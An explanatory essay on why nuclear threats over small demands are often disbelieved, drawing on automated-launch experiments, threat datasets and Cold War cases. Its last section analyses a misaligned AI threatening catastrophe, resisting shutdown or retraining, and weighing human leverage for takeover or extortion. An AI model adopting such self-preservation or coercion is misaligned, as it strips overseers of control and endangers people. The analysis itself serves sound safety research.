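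The Soviet Union partly automated the decision to launch a nuclear strike. Its *Perimeter* system, also called Dead Hand, used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether a communications link to the leadership still worked. If none did, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker, on the assumption that the leaders were dead. Some version may still be in use.

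The Soviet Perimeter system was meant to guarantee retaliation after a surprise attack, not to win concessions. It left the final decision to a person. Moscow also kept it secret during the Cold War, so it could hardly have been used to coerce the United States.

### Testing an automated threat

A fully automated system would not weigh the losses G + A and C against each other at the moment of punishment unless someone had programmed it to. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested whether people find a threat more convincing when such a system would carry it out.

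The scenario is set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, and Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version Putin would make the final decision, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order and, in the automated version, that the system was switched on.

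The researchers ran the experiment on two samples of the British public and on 117 members of parliament. Members of the public each read one version, while the parliamentarians read both in random order. The table shows how the automated threat changed their answers compared with the ordinary one.

| | 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | 117 members of parliament, October 2024 |
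|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO acted | 12.3 points higher | higher | no significant difference (about 39% in both versions) |
| Support for NATO action | lower | lower, but not significantly | about 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use by mistake | more than 13 points higher | higher | no significant difference |

In the 2023 sample, 20 percent strongly opposed military action when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 percent when it was not. Still, 42 to 47 percent supported action. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that many of these supporters felt bound by Britain's promise to defend Estonia or thought Russia was bluffing. The researchers had also expected an automated threat to make people more afraid of Russia and more supportive of military spending, but found no significant effect on either. Fear of Russia was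 already high in both versions, which left little room for it to rise.

Automation made the parliamentarians more willing to back down, but it did not make them think a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. Parliamentarians may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was involved, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented threat would give them a better excuse for retreating. If the second explanation is right, automation reduced the humiliation of conceding, which is part of D, without changing p.

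*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), a later essay for a general audience, calls the shifts of 9 to 13 points "meaningful but modest". The results are even weaker evidence about small demands, because NATO would have had a great deal to lose by abandoning Estonia. Schwartz and Horowitz also acknowledge that the threat could count as either deterrent or compellent. Respondents also didn't have to wonder whether the machine existed.

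### What the target has to see and trust

Outside an experiment, the target would have to find out for itself whether an automated launch system exists. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a government is very unlikely to share the system's source code, because an enemy might discover a weakness in it. Schelling had noticed decades earlier that evidence that proves a threat may also help the other side defeat it. If automated threats worked, governments would also have a reason to claim systems they had never built. Tests, public statements and spies might make a true claim more believable. As with recklessness, a small chance that the system is real could be enough to persuade the target to give in, but only until too many governments started bluffing.

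The target also has to believe that nobody can switch the machine off. After a refusal, the threatener would save itself 490 by cancelling the attack, so a target that suspects a hidden override will expect the threatener to use it. For the second public sample, Schwartz and Horowitz removed a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision, partly because a real system might well have an override. In that sample, the effect on support for military action was no longer statistically significant. This is consistent with irreversibility mattering, although the difference between the two samples could be due to chance.

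A threatener that really gave up the override would take the same gamble as a leader who staked everything on his reputation, and the risk of malfunction makes the gamble worse. Even if the target is certain to concede, a 1 percent chance that the machine destroys the city by mistake cuts the threatener's expected gain from 10 to about 5, and a 2 percent chance eliminates it.

The machine must also stop when the target complies. Schelling's ideal device was a black box with a roulette wheel inside that would spin once a day, and each spin might set off a war. He could not stop it himself, and it would keep running until the other side met his demands. Such a box is easier to design for deterrence than for compellence. Perimeter and the system in the Estonian scenario both do nothing until their sensors detect an explosion, a launch or aircraft. A machine built to extract a strip of coast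 would instead have to attack unless it detected that the target had given in.

Handing over a coast means moving garrisons, signing documents and arguing about where the new border runs. If a machine has to detect all this, a faulty sensor or a late signature could make it destroy a city whose government has already conceded. If the threatener decides what counts as compliance, it still has the control over the machine that it claimed to have given up. It could stop the machine after a refusal, which makes the threat doubtful, or leave it running after a concession and demand another strip of coast.

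## What the record of threats by nuclear-armed states shows

Governments have hardly ever made nuclear threats to win something small. Most of the historical evidence comes from ordinary threats by states that happened to have nuclear weapons. This evidence is fairly good for judging whether having the weapons helps a state get its way, but much poorer for judging how a target reacts when a state threatens to use them.

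### Two hundred threats

The main source, Sechser's Militarized Compellent Threats dataset, covers 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one or more states demanded a change and threatened force. States sometimes make demands jointly, so the episodes contain 242 pairs of threatener and target. The threatener had nuclear weapons in about fifty of those pairs. The dataset leaves out demands between states already at war, so it excludes the atomic bombing of Japan.

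Sechser and Fuhrmann analysed these threats in 2013 and found that nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than other states. Having more nuclear weapons than the target didn't help either.

*Standoffs*, the chapter of their 2017 book that returns to these threats, counts a threat as successful only if the target voluntarily met every demand and the threatener used no force. About 30 percent of all the threats pass that test. The chapter's simple comparisons look bad for nuclear weapons:

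| | With the nuclear advantage | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, threateners with and without nuclear weapons | 20% | 32% |
| Success rate, threateners with and without a nuclear monopoly over the target | 16% | 33% |
| Share of threateners, with and without nuclear weapons, that made a show of force | 78% | 74% |

Sechser and Fuhrmann also ran a statistical model that accounted for conventional strength, past conflict, the issue in dispute and shows of force. The predicted chance of success fell from 41 to 29 percent when the threatener had nuclear weapons, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it doesn't establish that nuclear weapons make threats less effective. The researchers got similar results when they looked only at the years after 1945 and when they relaxed the definition of success to allow partial compliance and up to 100 deaths on the target's side.

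A study with too few cases can miss a real effect. If we treat the threats as independent, a rough 95 percent range for the unadjusted difference runs from nuclear states doing 25 percentage points worse to doing about 1 point better. A large nuclear advantage is therefore unlikely on the raw figures, at least among the threats that states chose to make.

However, eleven of the 41 failures are odd tests of nuclear intimidation, because the states making the threats had not acknowledged having nuclear weapons. Six were South African threats in the 1980s, all demanding that neighbours stop helping the African National Congress. South Africa did not admit to having nuclear weapons until 1993. The other five were threats by Israel, which has never officially confirmed that it has them. Foreign governments had suspicions about both countries, but it is hard to frighten anyone with a weapon you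 won't acknowledge. Without those eleven cases, nuclear states succeeded in ten of 40 attempts, or 25 percent, which is closer to the rate for other states but still below it.

The ten successes are also less impressive than they look, because they come from only seven episodes. The Bosnian Serbs' withdrawal of heavy artillery from around Sarajevo in 1994 counts as three successes, one each for Britain, France and the United States. Sechser and Fuhrmann see even an implied nuclear threat in only two of the seven episodes, Suez and Cuba.

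### Three small demands that failed

Three of the failures were American attempts to recover captives from much weaker countries. *Standoffs* uses them as evidence that nuclear superiority doesn't help even when the target could give in without much material loss.

In 1968, North Korea held the crew of the USS Pueblo for eleven months despite America's nuclear arsenal. Downes and Glaser leave the crisis out of their list because Washington made no nuclear threat. The case shows that the existence of American nuclear weapons was not enough to make North Korea release the crew quickly, but it can't show how Pyongyang would have responded to a nuclear ultimatum.

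The Mayaguez was an American merchant ship that Cambodia's Khmer Rouge government seized on 12 May 1975. President Gerald Ford demanded its return and within three days sent Marines to an island where he believed the crew were being held. The crew were elsewhere, and Cambodia released them the same day. The operation killed 41 American servicemen, including 23 in a helicopter crash in Thailand. The dataset treats this as a failed threat because the United States used force. But the Khmer Rouge had been in power for less than a month and had little time to answer. At about the time the Marines were landing, Cambodian radio announced that the ship could leave. The threat might have worked if Ford had waited another day, or the Cambodians might have been stalling.

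Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and Iran held 52 of the hostages for 444 days. It released them in January 1981 under an agreement that unfroze Iranian assets. This was a much longer test, and Iran was plainly willing to defy a nuclear power. But the hostages were valuable to Iran's new rulers, who used the confrontation against their rivals at home. As with the Pueblo, D was probably larger than the material value of the prisoners.

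All three demands were for people whom a nuclear strike might have killed. A government holding a strip of coast or a disputed island wouldn't have that protection, so it might have more reason to worry about a nuclear threat than North Korea or Iran had. It would still have good reason to doubt the threat, as explained earlier, but we can't judge from these cases how strong that reason would be.

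The three cases are better evidence against the claim, made in 1956 by Paul Nitze, an architect of American nuclear strategy, that the very existence of atomic weapons would affect all future wars, whether or not anyone used them. If so, the United States should have found it easy to recover a few dozen captives from countries that had no nuclear weapons.

### Why other datasets give other answers

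Other studies have found that nuclear weapons do help. *Winning with the Bomb* (2009), by Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal, and a 2013 article by Matthew Kroenig both used the International Crisis Behavior dataset, which records crises rather than threats. The table follows Downes and Glaser's description of these two studies, including their estimate of how many cases contain a nuclear threat backing a demand for change.

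| | Cases | What counts as success | Finding | Cases with a nuclear compellent threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sechser and Fuhrmann | 242 pairs of states, about 50 with a nuclear-armed threatener | The target gives in | No nuclear advantage | 12% of the 50 |
| Beardsley and Asal | 79 pairs in 36 crises, with at least one nuclear-armed state | Prevailing in the crisis | A nuclear monopoly helps, but the advantage shrinks or vanishes if both sides have the weapons | 6% |
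| Kroenig | 52 pairs in 20 crises, with nuclear weapons on both sides | Prevailing in the crisis | The side with more weapons is more likely to win | 17% |

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a state can prevail in a crisis without persuading its enemy. Many studies count the 1991 Gulf War as an American crisis victory, even though the ultimatum that preceded it failed. A dataset full of such cases may show that powerful states tend to win without showing that their enemies believed their threats.

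Some of the crises in the dataset involved no threat. In 1964, American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers to rescue hostages from rebels in the Congo, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The dataset records a victory for the United States and a defeat for the Soviet Union, so a statistical model counts the rescue as one nuclear power beating another. But the United States had demanded nothing from the Soviet Union and won no concession from it. *Standoffs* cites an analysis that found no coercive threat in about 85 percent of the dataset's crises.

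The studies also compare different things. Kroenig compares nuclear-armed states with each other, asking whether the side with more warheads beats the side with fewer. Sechser and Fuhrmann can compare states that have nuclear weapons with states that don't, and only that comparison can show whether having the weapons makes a threat more likely to succeed.

With only twenty crises, reclassifying two or three can change the result. *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It* (Logan 2022) reports that statistical research on nuclear superiority has produced conflicting results. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter* makes the more basic objection that researchers treat singular crises as interchangeable data points, although personalities and accidents decided them. This objection also applies to findings of no effect, though it is less damaging to a study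 of 242 pairs.

### Victories that leave no trace

All of these studies also face a *selection effect*. States choose which disputes to enter, so the disputes that scholars can observe are not a fair sample of those that might have happened. This could make nuclear weapons look useless even if they were very useful.

The success rates of threats can conceal a large nuclear advantage because they leave out governments that concede before being threatened. Suppose a nuclear-armed state wants small concessions in 100 disputes. In 60 of them, the other government quietly gives in before anyone makes a threat. The remaining 40 governments are stubborn, and only eight concede when threatened. The state's threats have a success rate of 20 percent, but it gets its way 68 times. Suppose a state without nuclear weapons wants the same concessions. Only 20 governments give in early, and 26 of the other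 80 concede when threatened. Its threats have a higher success rate, about 32 percent, but it gets its way only 46 times. The two success rates in this example are the same as those in the real data.

If easy targets gave in early, nuclear states might be left with mostly difficult demands. Sechser and Fuhrmann looked for signs of this, but found that only 51 percent of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or another country's leadership, compared with 72 percent of other states' demands. They still found no nuclear advantage when they used a model that jointly estimates whether a state makes a threat and whether the threat succeeds.

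These checks help but don't settle the matter. Territory and leadership are only rough signs of how much a government cares, since some governments would sooner fight over an insult than over an island, and critics have attacked the measure. A model of which threats occur can adjust only for what researchers have measured, and nobody has a list of the threats that states considered and dropped.

The bias could also run in the other direction and make the success rate too high. A nuclear power may not bother to threaten a target it knows is determined, so the recorded threats would be aimed mostly at weaker-willed targets.

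In *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority*, Fanlo and Sukin (2023) argue that a state with a vastly smaller arsenal than its opponent risks annihilation in a nuclear war, so it will give in before a crisis begins unless giving in would also threaten its existence. The weaker states that do enter crises are therefore desperate, and they will accept more nuclear risk than a stronger opponent with less to lose. The paper's crisis data fit this argument, since superiority is associated with victory when the two arsenals are similar in size, but the association weakens as the gap grows. A Carnegie Endowment policy paper, *When Nuclear Superiority Isn’t Superior* (2023), raises the possibility that a larger arsenal might even be a disadvantage.

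Giving up a strip of coast wouldn't threaten a state's existence, so the argument implies that a much weaker nuclear state should yield to this modest demand without a crisis. The disproportion problem predicts that it would keep the coast because it wouldn't believe the threat. If the argument also applied to states without nuclear weapons, North Korea should have returned the Pueblo's crew at once. It didn't, but we can't infer from one or two visible refusals how many governments gave way quietly.

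Concessions made in anticipation of a nuclear threat would be missing from the record of threats, but Downes and Glaser doubt there are many and know of no large one. For small issues, they argue instead that if the stronger state accepts the nuclear taboo, the weaker one would not expect a nuclear threat. That may well be right, but we can't use it as evidence because it assumes that targets don't take such threats seriously, which is what we want to find out.

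Scholars have also looked for concessions that follow when a state merely acquires nuclear weapons. Nicholas Anderson, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro proposed four cases in 2019, but in three the concessions came from the new nuclear state's own allies. In the fourth, the United States recognized communist China and loosened its ties with Taiwan after China had built the bomb in the 1960s. The United States had other reasons to do this, above all its rivalry with the Soviet Union.

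### Ten nuclear threats

Downes and Glaser count only *nuclear compellent threats*, which combine a demand for change with an explicit or tacit threat to use a nuclear weapon. They find ten since 1945, but the number depends heavily on the definition. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Voice of America counted 135 Russian "nuclear threats" between February 2022 and December 2024, but that count was not limited to threats tied to a demand for change.

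| Year | Threatener and target | Demand | Nuclear threat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States, Japan | Surrender unconditionally | Truman warned of more atomic bombs after Hiroshima | Success |
| 1956 | Soviet Union, Britain and France | Leave the Suez Canal area | Letters hinting at attack with "rocket weapons" | Targets complied, probably for other reasons |
| 1958 | Soviet Union, Western powers | Leave West Berlin | Nuclear tests and missiles in East Germany | Failure |
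| 1961 | Soviet Union, Western powers | Leave West Berlin | About fifty nuclear tests | Failure |
| 1962 | United States, Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Higher nuclear alert | Success |
| June 1969 | Soviet Union, China | Resume border talks | Bombers practised attacks on mock nuclear plants | Failure |
| August 1969 | Soviet Union, China | Resume border talks | Diplomats asked how others would react to a nuclear strike | Success |
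| October 1969 | United States, Soviet Union and North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | Nixon's nuclear alert | Failure |
| 1973 | United States, Egypt | Withdraw a request for American and Soviet troops | A hint that nuclear powers might clash in Egypt | Target complied, probably for other reasons |
| 2001–02 | India, Pakistan | Stop supporting militants and hand over twenty suspects | Missile movements and a test | Failure after minor concessions |

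Downes and Glaser report a 30 percent success rate, based on three successes in ten cases. With so few cases, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 percent. The rate also depends on how cases are chosen and coded. It rises to 40 percent if Suez counts as a success, as it does in Sechser and Fuhrmann's dataset. It falls to 22 percent if we leave out Japan, where the threatener had just destroyed a city. A published version, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser, 2026), keeps the main argument, but its abstract doesn't give a success rate.

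They argue that six conditions affect whether such a threat should work. The threatener is in the strongest position if it can do much more nuclear damage than the target can, would suffer little from retaliation, cares more about the issue than the target does, and has a great deal at stake in absolute terms. It also helps if the threatener doesn't feel bound by the nuclear taboo and has no easy conventional way to get what it wants.

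A threatener with a modest demand usually has little at stake in absolute terms, and a larger arsenal may not make up for that. Downes and Glaser, unlike Kroenig, think extra warheads give no significant bargaining advantage once each side can destroy everything the other values.

Even these conditions usually don't predict who will win, because, as in Fearon's model, both sides weighed most of them before entering the crisis. Suppose ten governments have a quarrel with a nuclear-armed neighbour, and seven decide that the issue isn't worth the danger. The three that persist are unusually determined or well armed. If the neighbour now makes a nuclear threat, its advantage has already had its effect by deterring the other seven. Downes and Glaser call these *selection* cases and expect the outcome to depend on what each side reveals about its determination during the crisis.

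In *surprise* cases, the target did not expect nuclear weapons to play a part and had no chance to back out in time, so the threatener's nuclear advantage should matter more. Japan is the clearest example, since its leaders did not know that the United States had an atomic bomb. After Hiroshima, they had little doubt that more bombs would follow. Historians still disagree about how much the bombs contributed to Japan's surrender, because the Soviet Union attacked three days after Hiroshima.

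Two of the four surprise threats succeeded, as did one of the six others. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. The theory uses six conditions and two kinds of crisis to explain ten threats, and it predicts both successes and failures in the selection cases, so almost any result in those cases would be consistent with it. Downes and Glaser say that only one case followed the long path of escalation that their selection theory describes.

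### How Moscow got China to talk

The Sino-Soviet crisis of 1969 is the most useful case for our question because Moscow made only a small demand, that China return to border talks.

On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and killed about thirty soldiers. A larger clash followed on 15 March. Mao Zedong seems to have wanted only to discourage Soviet provocations, and told his forces to stop fighting after the second clash. Soviet leaders, who knew that China could field far more troops, feared a much bigger attack. They threatened nuclear retaliation to deter it and repeatedly proposed negotiations, but China ignored the proposals.

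In June the Soviet air force moved nuclear-capable bombers to the Far East, where they practised attacking models of Chinese nuclear facilities. Beijing still refused to talk and rejected a proposal for a high-level meeting in July. Mao thought the border mattered too little to Moscow for a nuclear strike to make sense. In the terms used earlier, he believed the Soviet Union's G was small, so p was low. This looks very much like a target dismissing a disproportionate threat.

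In August Soviet diplomats began asking other communist parties, East European allies and the United States how they would react to an attack on China's nuclear facilities. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, told reporters about the inquiries on 27 August. That day the Chinese leadership put Zhou Enlai, the premier, in charge of a group to organise the evacuation of people and industries from the big cities. City residents began digging shelters, and the army mobilised along the border. Mao warned that one atomic bomb could kill all the party's leaders if they stayed together in Beijing.

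Zhou met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Beijing airport on 11 September, and they agreed in principle to settle the dispute by negotiation. But China still wanted Moscow to admit that the border rested on "unequal treaties". Chinese leaders noticed that no Soviet officials had met Kosygin's plane when he got home, and suspected that his colleagues disagreed with him. A Russian journalist with links to the KGB then wrote in a London newspaper that Soviet weapons were aimed at China's nuclear plants. China carried out two nuclear tests in late September and prepared for an attack on 1 October, its national day. On 7 October, China agreed to talks without conditions.

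Downes and Glaser conclude that the August threat worked because asking foreign governments about a strike showed how seriously Moscow took the crisis. A bluffing government had less reason to sound out its allies and risk embarrassment. The Soviet Union also had a plausible motive to attack. It lacked an easy conventional option and believed it could destroy China's small arsenal in a first strike. A successful strike would have removed a growing danger as well as punishing China for refusing to talk, so G was much larger than the value of a meeting.

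China lost little by agreeing. Its leaders kept preparing for a surprise attack until the talks opened on 20 October, so they evidently didn't think complying had made them safe. But D was so small that even a modest reduction in the danger made agreeing worthwhile.

Sechser and Fuhrmann accept in their 2017 book that the Soviet Union created a credible threat of nuclear attack, but they call the result a "feeble" success because China made no concessions once the talks began. Downes and Glaser reply that the Soviet threats had ended by then, and that the Soviet Union had demanded only talks. The statistical chapter of the same book, *Standoffs*, counts the episode as a failure under its strict definition, because some fighting came first, and as a success under a looser one.

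Fear may not have been the only reason for the concession. During the crisis, Romanian diplomats told Beijing that the United States wanted better relations. Hyun-Binn Cho argued in 2021 that this supported a Chinese view that talking to Moscow would help China get closer to Washington. Downes and Glaser answer that he has no direct evidence from Mao or his inner circle, and that the Chinese notes of the key meeting with the Romanians don't mention the message. The evacuations are strong evidence of fear, which probably contributed to the decision.

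### What Khrushchev feared in Cuba

In October 1962 both sides thought the stakes were large. Nikita Khrushchev had expected to get nuclear missiles working in Cuba before the United States noticed, so he did not plan for a nuclear crisis. American aircraft photographed the sites, and on 22 October President Kennedy publicly demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. He announced a naval blockade and put American forces on higher alert. Two days later the United States raised its nuclear forces to DEFCON 2, the second-highest alert level.

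By the morning of 25 October Khrushchev had decided that he couldn't keep the missiles without going to war. Downes and Glaser list DEFCON 2 as the American nuclear threat in this case, but they also report that news of it reached Moscow too late to influence his decision. He feared an invasion of Cuba because he thought a conventional war would turn into a nuclear one. He could fear this without believing that Kennedy would deliberately destroy Soviet cities, so the case is closer to Schelling's shared slope than to a plain threat of nuclear attack.

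The fear also affected Kennedy. The United States had a great advantage in both nuclear and conventional forces, but he believed that attacking Cuba would lead to a nuclear war in which the damage to America would far exceed anything at stake. So the Americans succeeded partly by making concessions. Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and agreed privately to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev demanded less when he thought the danger was greater. When he heard about DEFCON 2, he asked only for the promise not to invade. When no attack came, he asked for the missiles in Turkey to be removed as well.

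Kennedy could make Khrushchev fear a war because the missiles in Cuba mattered enough to Kennedy that he blockaded the island and prepared to invade it. He probably would not have run the same risk over a fishing dispute.

### Has anyone threatened catastrophe over something small?

Properly testing whether targets treat such threats as bluffs would require many clear nuclear threats over minor demands, and records of what the targets thought. The dataset of 242 pairs can't support that test, because nearly all of its nuclear-armed threateners left their nuclear weapons out of the dispute. Only a few of the ten nuclear threats come close to the kind of case the test requires.

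In August 1969, Moscow threatened China to get a small concession, a meeting, and China believed the threat. But Moscow had much more at stake than the meeting, so the case is a reason not to judge a threat by the size of the demand alone.

In October 1973, near the end of the Yom Kippur War, Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, asked the United States and the Soviet Union to send troops. Nixon told him that Washington could not agree, and asked him to consider what would happen to his country if two nuclear powers confronted each other there. Sadat could drop the request without abandoning his main aim of stopping the Israeli advance. According to a Soviet official's second-hand account, Sadat dismissed the American nuclear alert as "cheap blackmail that could not frighten anyone". This is a poor example of disbelief in a nuclear threat, because the alert was aimed at Moscow and Nixon's message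 to Sadat was so vague that it barely counts as one.

The Suez crisis of 1956 is the best evidence of a target calling a bluff. In an unusually explicit letter, the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, asked the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, what position Britain would be in if a stronger state attacked it with rockets. Moscow had much less at stake in Egypt than Britain and France did, and had stayed out of the crisis until then. Eden and his colleagues did not seem very worried, and Soviet records later confirmed that the threat was a bluff. But the Soviet Union couldn't have carried out the nuclear attacks it hinted at, so we can't tell whether the British doubted its willingness to attack or its ability to. The demand also wasn't modest, because Britain would have had to leave Egypt in the middle of a war.

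Nuclear powers have wanted many small things from weaker countries but have rarely made nuclear threats to get them. They would presumably have made more if they had expected such threats to succeed easily. Sechser and Fuhrmann point out that leaders often chose not to use their arsenals for pressure even when that meant political defeat. The simplest explanation is that leaders expected targets to disbelieve them, but they may also have found the threat immoral, feared how allies would react, or thought that sanctions or an ordinary air strike would be enough. The historical record rarely lets us tell these motives apart. The rarity of threats is also evidence only about what leaders expected, which may differ from what targets would have believed.

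Restraint in making nuclear threats might even make the next one more believable. Downes and Glaser mention in a footnote that if there is a norm against making any nuclear threats, a government that breaks it may be showing that it cares unusually strongly about the issue. A target that had never received such a threat over a strip of coast would also have no past bluffs to compare it with.

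## Which costs and stakes would change if the threatener were a misaligned AI

A state that destroyed a city over a strip of coast would lose trade and allies, and perhaps some of its own cities. A misaligned AI might have none of these to lose. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that studies global risks, lists the ability to threaten destruction among seven ways an AI could gain power over people. But people would still have reason to doubt a threat unless the AI would do better by carrying it out than by backing down (G + A > C).

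Researchers who study conflict between people and AI mostly ask whether an AI would fight, trade or take what it wants. Applying their work to threats is an inference, and it requires treating an AI as having preferences. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, infers those preferences from what a system reliably does and makes no claim about its inner life. The numbers in the examples are invented.

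### Needing people to stay alive

Today's AI systems would stop working without people. They run on electricity from grids that people maintain, and on specialised chips that last about five to seven years, according to a post by the research group AI Impacts. Replacing the chips requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever built, and much of the know-how exists only in engineers' heads. The post concludes that an AI that killed everyone would probably destroy itself too. A RAND study lists the ability to operate without human maintainers among four things an AI would need to drive humanity extinct, according to the technology news site The Sociable.

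A very capable AI might work out how to run the supply chain alone. AI Impacts replies that it would be betting its future on untested skills, and that people would notice an AI practising chip manufacture much more easily than one hiding its goals. The AI might also coerce or persuade the engineers it needed, though it would have to win over a large and scattered group. One reader objected that the post overstates these problems because it includes no serious attempt to solve them from the AI's side. An AI with no long-term goals might not mind destroying itself, but it would also have less reason to seek power.

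Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, uses the term "self-sufficient AI population" in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence for AIs with enough chips, power plants, factories and robots to keep making copies of themselves if every human died. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when this might happen. Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

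Lee doubts that robots will soon be as dexterous, durable and cheap to repair as human bodies. He also suspects that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks still there. Cotra expects companies to train AI on the industry's unwritten knowledge because automating chip production would be profitable, and expects later systems to learn unfamiliar tasks by trial and error.

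If an AI destroyed one city, most of the people it needs would survive. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people currently keep AI running. If the number is 30 million and they are spread evenly across the world's population, a city of 8 million contains about 30,000 of them, or 0.1 percent. This suggests that losing those workers would threaten the AI less than the other 99.9 percent refusing to keep it running. Their refusal could be fatal to the AI, but they would have to act together and give up whatever they relied on it for.

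This restraint could weaken long before AI is fully self-sufficient. Cotra points out that once AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people, coerced workers or willing helpers might be enough. Lee doubts the number will fall that far soon, because robots may do 99 percent of a job and still need a person on site for the rest, such as at a Chilean mine or up a telephone pole.

### Destroying what it wants

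A catastrophe might also destroy things the AI values. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) describes an AI that cares nothing for human welfare and wants zinc to make paperclips. People own the zinc, so the AI can buy or steal it. If people can punish theft harshly enough, and would rather bear the burden of punishing than accept the theft, the AI does better by trading.

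Thompson then takes away people's advantages one at a time. If they can't punish the AI but can move to a rival, the AI has to limit what it takes or they will leave. If they can't leave, a patient AI still benefits from their future output, so it takes some of what they produce but leaves them enough to keep producing. If the AI has no long-term stake in them, they can threaten to produce only enough to live on, which gives the AI a reason to pay in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires a short-sighted AI that people can neither punish nor escape.

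If an AI wants people's future output, C is large when it threatens to destroy a city, because a ruined city produces nothing. But the AI may still want to extort people, much as an autocrat collects taxes by threatening those who don't pay. This suggests that an interest in human output makes a catastrophic threat harder to believe but doesn't protect people from smaller, believable ones.

Thompson's argument is weaker if the AI could produce more with people's land and energy than people could. The AI would then gain by taking those resources, however patient it was.

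### What people and other AIs could do in return

Mohseni's model shows how much people could still get from an AI that doesn't care about them. The two sides divide a fixed stock of resources. Let θ be the share of its full output that the AI could produce without people, and γ the share it would lose if bargaining broke down and people fought back. If people need a share x of the resources to be as well off as before AI, the AI will agree to give them that much only if

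**x < (1 − θ) + γ.**

Suppose people need 10 percent. If the AI would lose 8 percent of its output without them and they could destroy another 5 percent, their leverage is 13 percent, which is enough. If the AI becomes fully independent, only the 5 percent remains, which is too little. If it then becomes ten times as productive while people can do only as much damage as before, their leverage falls to 0.5 percent. Mohseni assumes that as AI improves, it will depend less on people and they will be able to destroy a smaller share of its output, but doesn't show that this must happen.

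In the threatener's condition, C includes the damage people could do. Suppose that damage is 450 units and the AI would gain 10 by punishing a refusal. Becoming more productive wouldn't reduce the 450, so the AI would still back down unless it could also do much more with whatever it gained by punishing.

At present, states probably could do serious damage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states could sabotage a dangerous AI project fairly easily, by cyberattack or by striking its data centres. They think this could deter governments from seeking to dominate others through AI, and also worry about a government losing control of its system. A government can call off a project to avoid sabotage, whereas an AI that has escaped control would have to be deterred directly.

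People might also hesitate to retaliate. Goldstein points out in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that data centres may be inside cities, so attacking them could kill many civilians. If people would lose more than they could gain by retaliating, the AI may doubt their threat to do so, just as a target doubts a threat of disproportionate force. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building AI infrastructure far from population centres, which would make retaliation less destructive and the threat of it more believable.

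*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that nobody could coerce an uncontrolled AI by threatening retaliation. Sanctions, legal liability and even force might lose their effect once the AI could copy itself and secure its own computing power or energy. That is plausible if people can't find or reach all the copies. But the paper also describes this AI as self-preserving, so it would have something to lose if people could reach the copies.

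Other AIs might also retaliate to protect themselves or the people they work with. A reader of the 80,000 Hours article argued that a slow takeover would give AIs with conflicting goals time to emerge and fight one another. Mohseni is less optimistic that people would benefit from such rivalry, because AIs competing for human partners will offer no more than human help is worth to them, and copies of one model may bargain as a single party.

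### When a modest demand is vital to the AI

Most people would regard switching off or retraining a faulty program as routine maintenance. An AI that pursues a goal might consider it vital to avoid both, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off, and retraining might give it a different one. So G could be very large even if people think the AI is asking for little.

Goldstein thinks compromise over an off-switch would be unusually difficult, because whoever controls the switch gains power in every later dispute. He compares the switch to the Golan Heights, high ground that Israel captured from Syria in 1967 and that would give either side a military advantage. An AI's freedom to improve itself raises the same difficulty, since allowing even a little improvement shifts some power to the AI.

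Mohseni reaches a similar result for an AI with a limited goal that has nearly all the bargaining power. Let ρ be the chance that people who control the AI will correct it, g how well it is achieving its goal, and c how much people value being able to correct it. The AI leaves people in control only if the weight it gives to their welfare is at least

**ρg / (ρg + c).**

The more likely oversight is to correct an AI, the more the AI has to care about people before it will accept oversight. With g at 0.8 and c at 0.2, it must give people's welfare a weight of about 0.29 if the chance of correction is 10 percent, and about 0.67 if the chance is 50 percent.

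The AI's choice also depends on what happens if it doesn't fight. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a game in which people either trust an AI or act against it first, and the AI either cooperates or fights. When people trust it, the AI fights only if it expects to do better by fighting than by cooperating. This suggests that a plan to switch the AI off would make cooperating less attractive to it and make its threat to resist easier to believe.

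But a large stake makes G large only if carrying out the threat protects the AI's survival or gains it something else. If destroying a city wouldn't prevent the shutdown, the AI would gain only by teaching people a lesson, and it can't benefit from that itself if it is about to disappear. It might still care about the lesson if copies with the same goals survive. If there are thousands of copies, though, losing one may hardly matter to it, so switching that one off would put little at stake.

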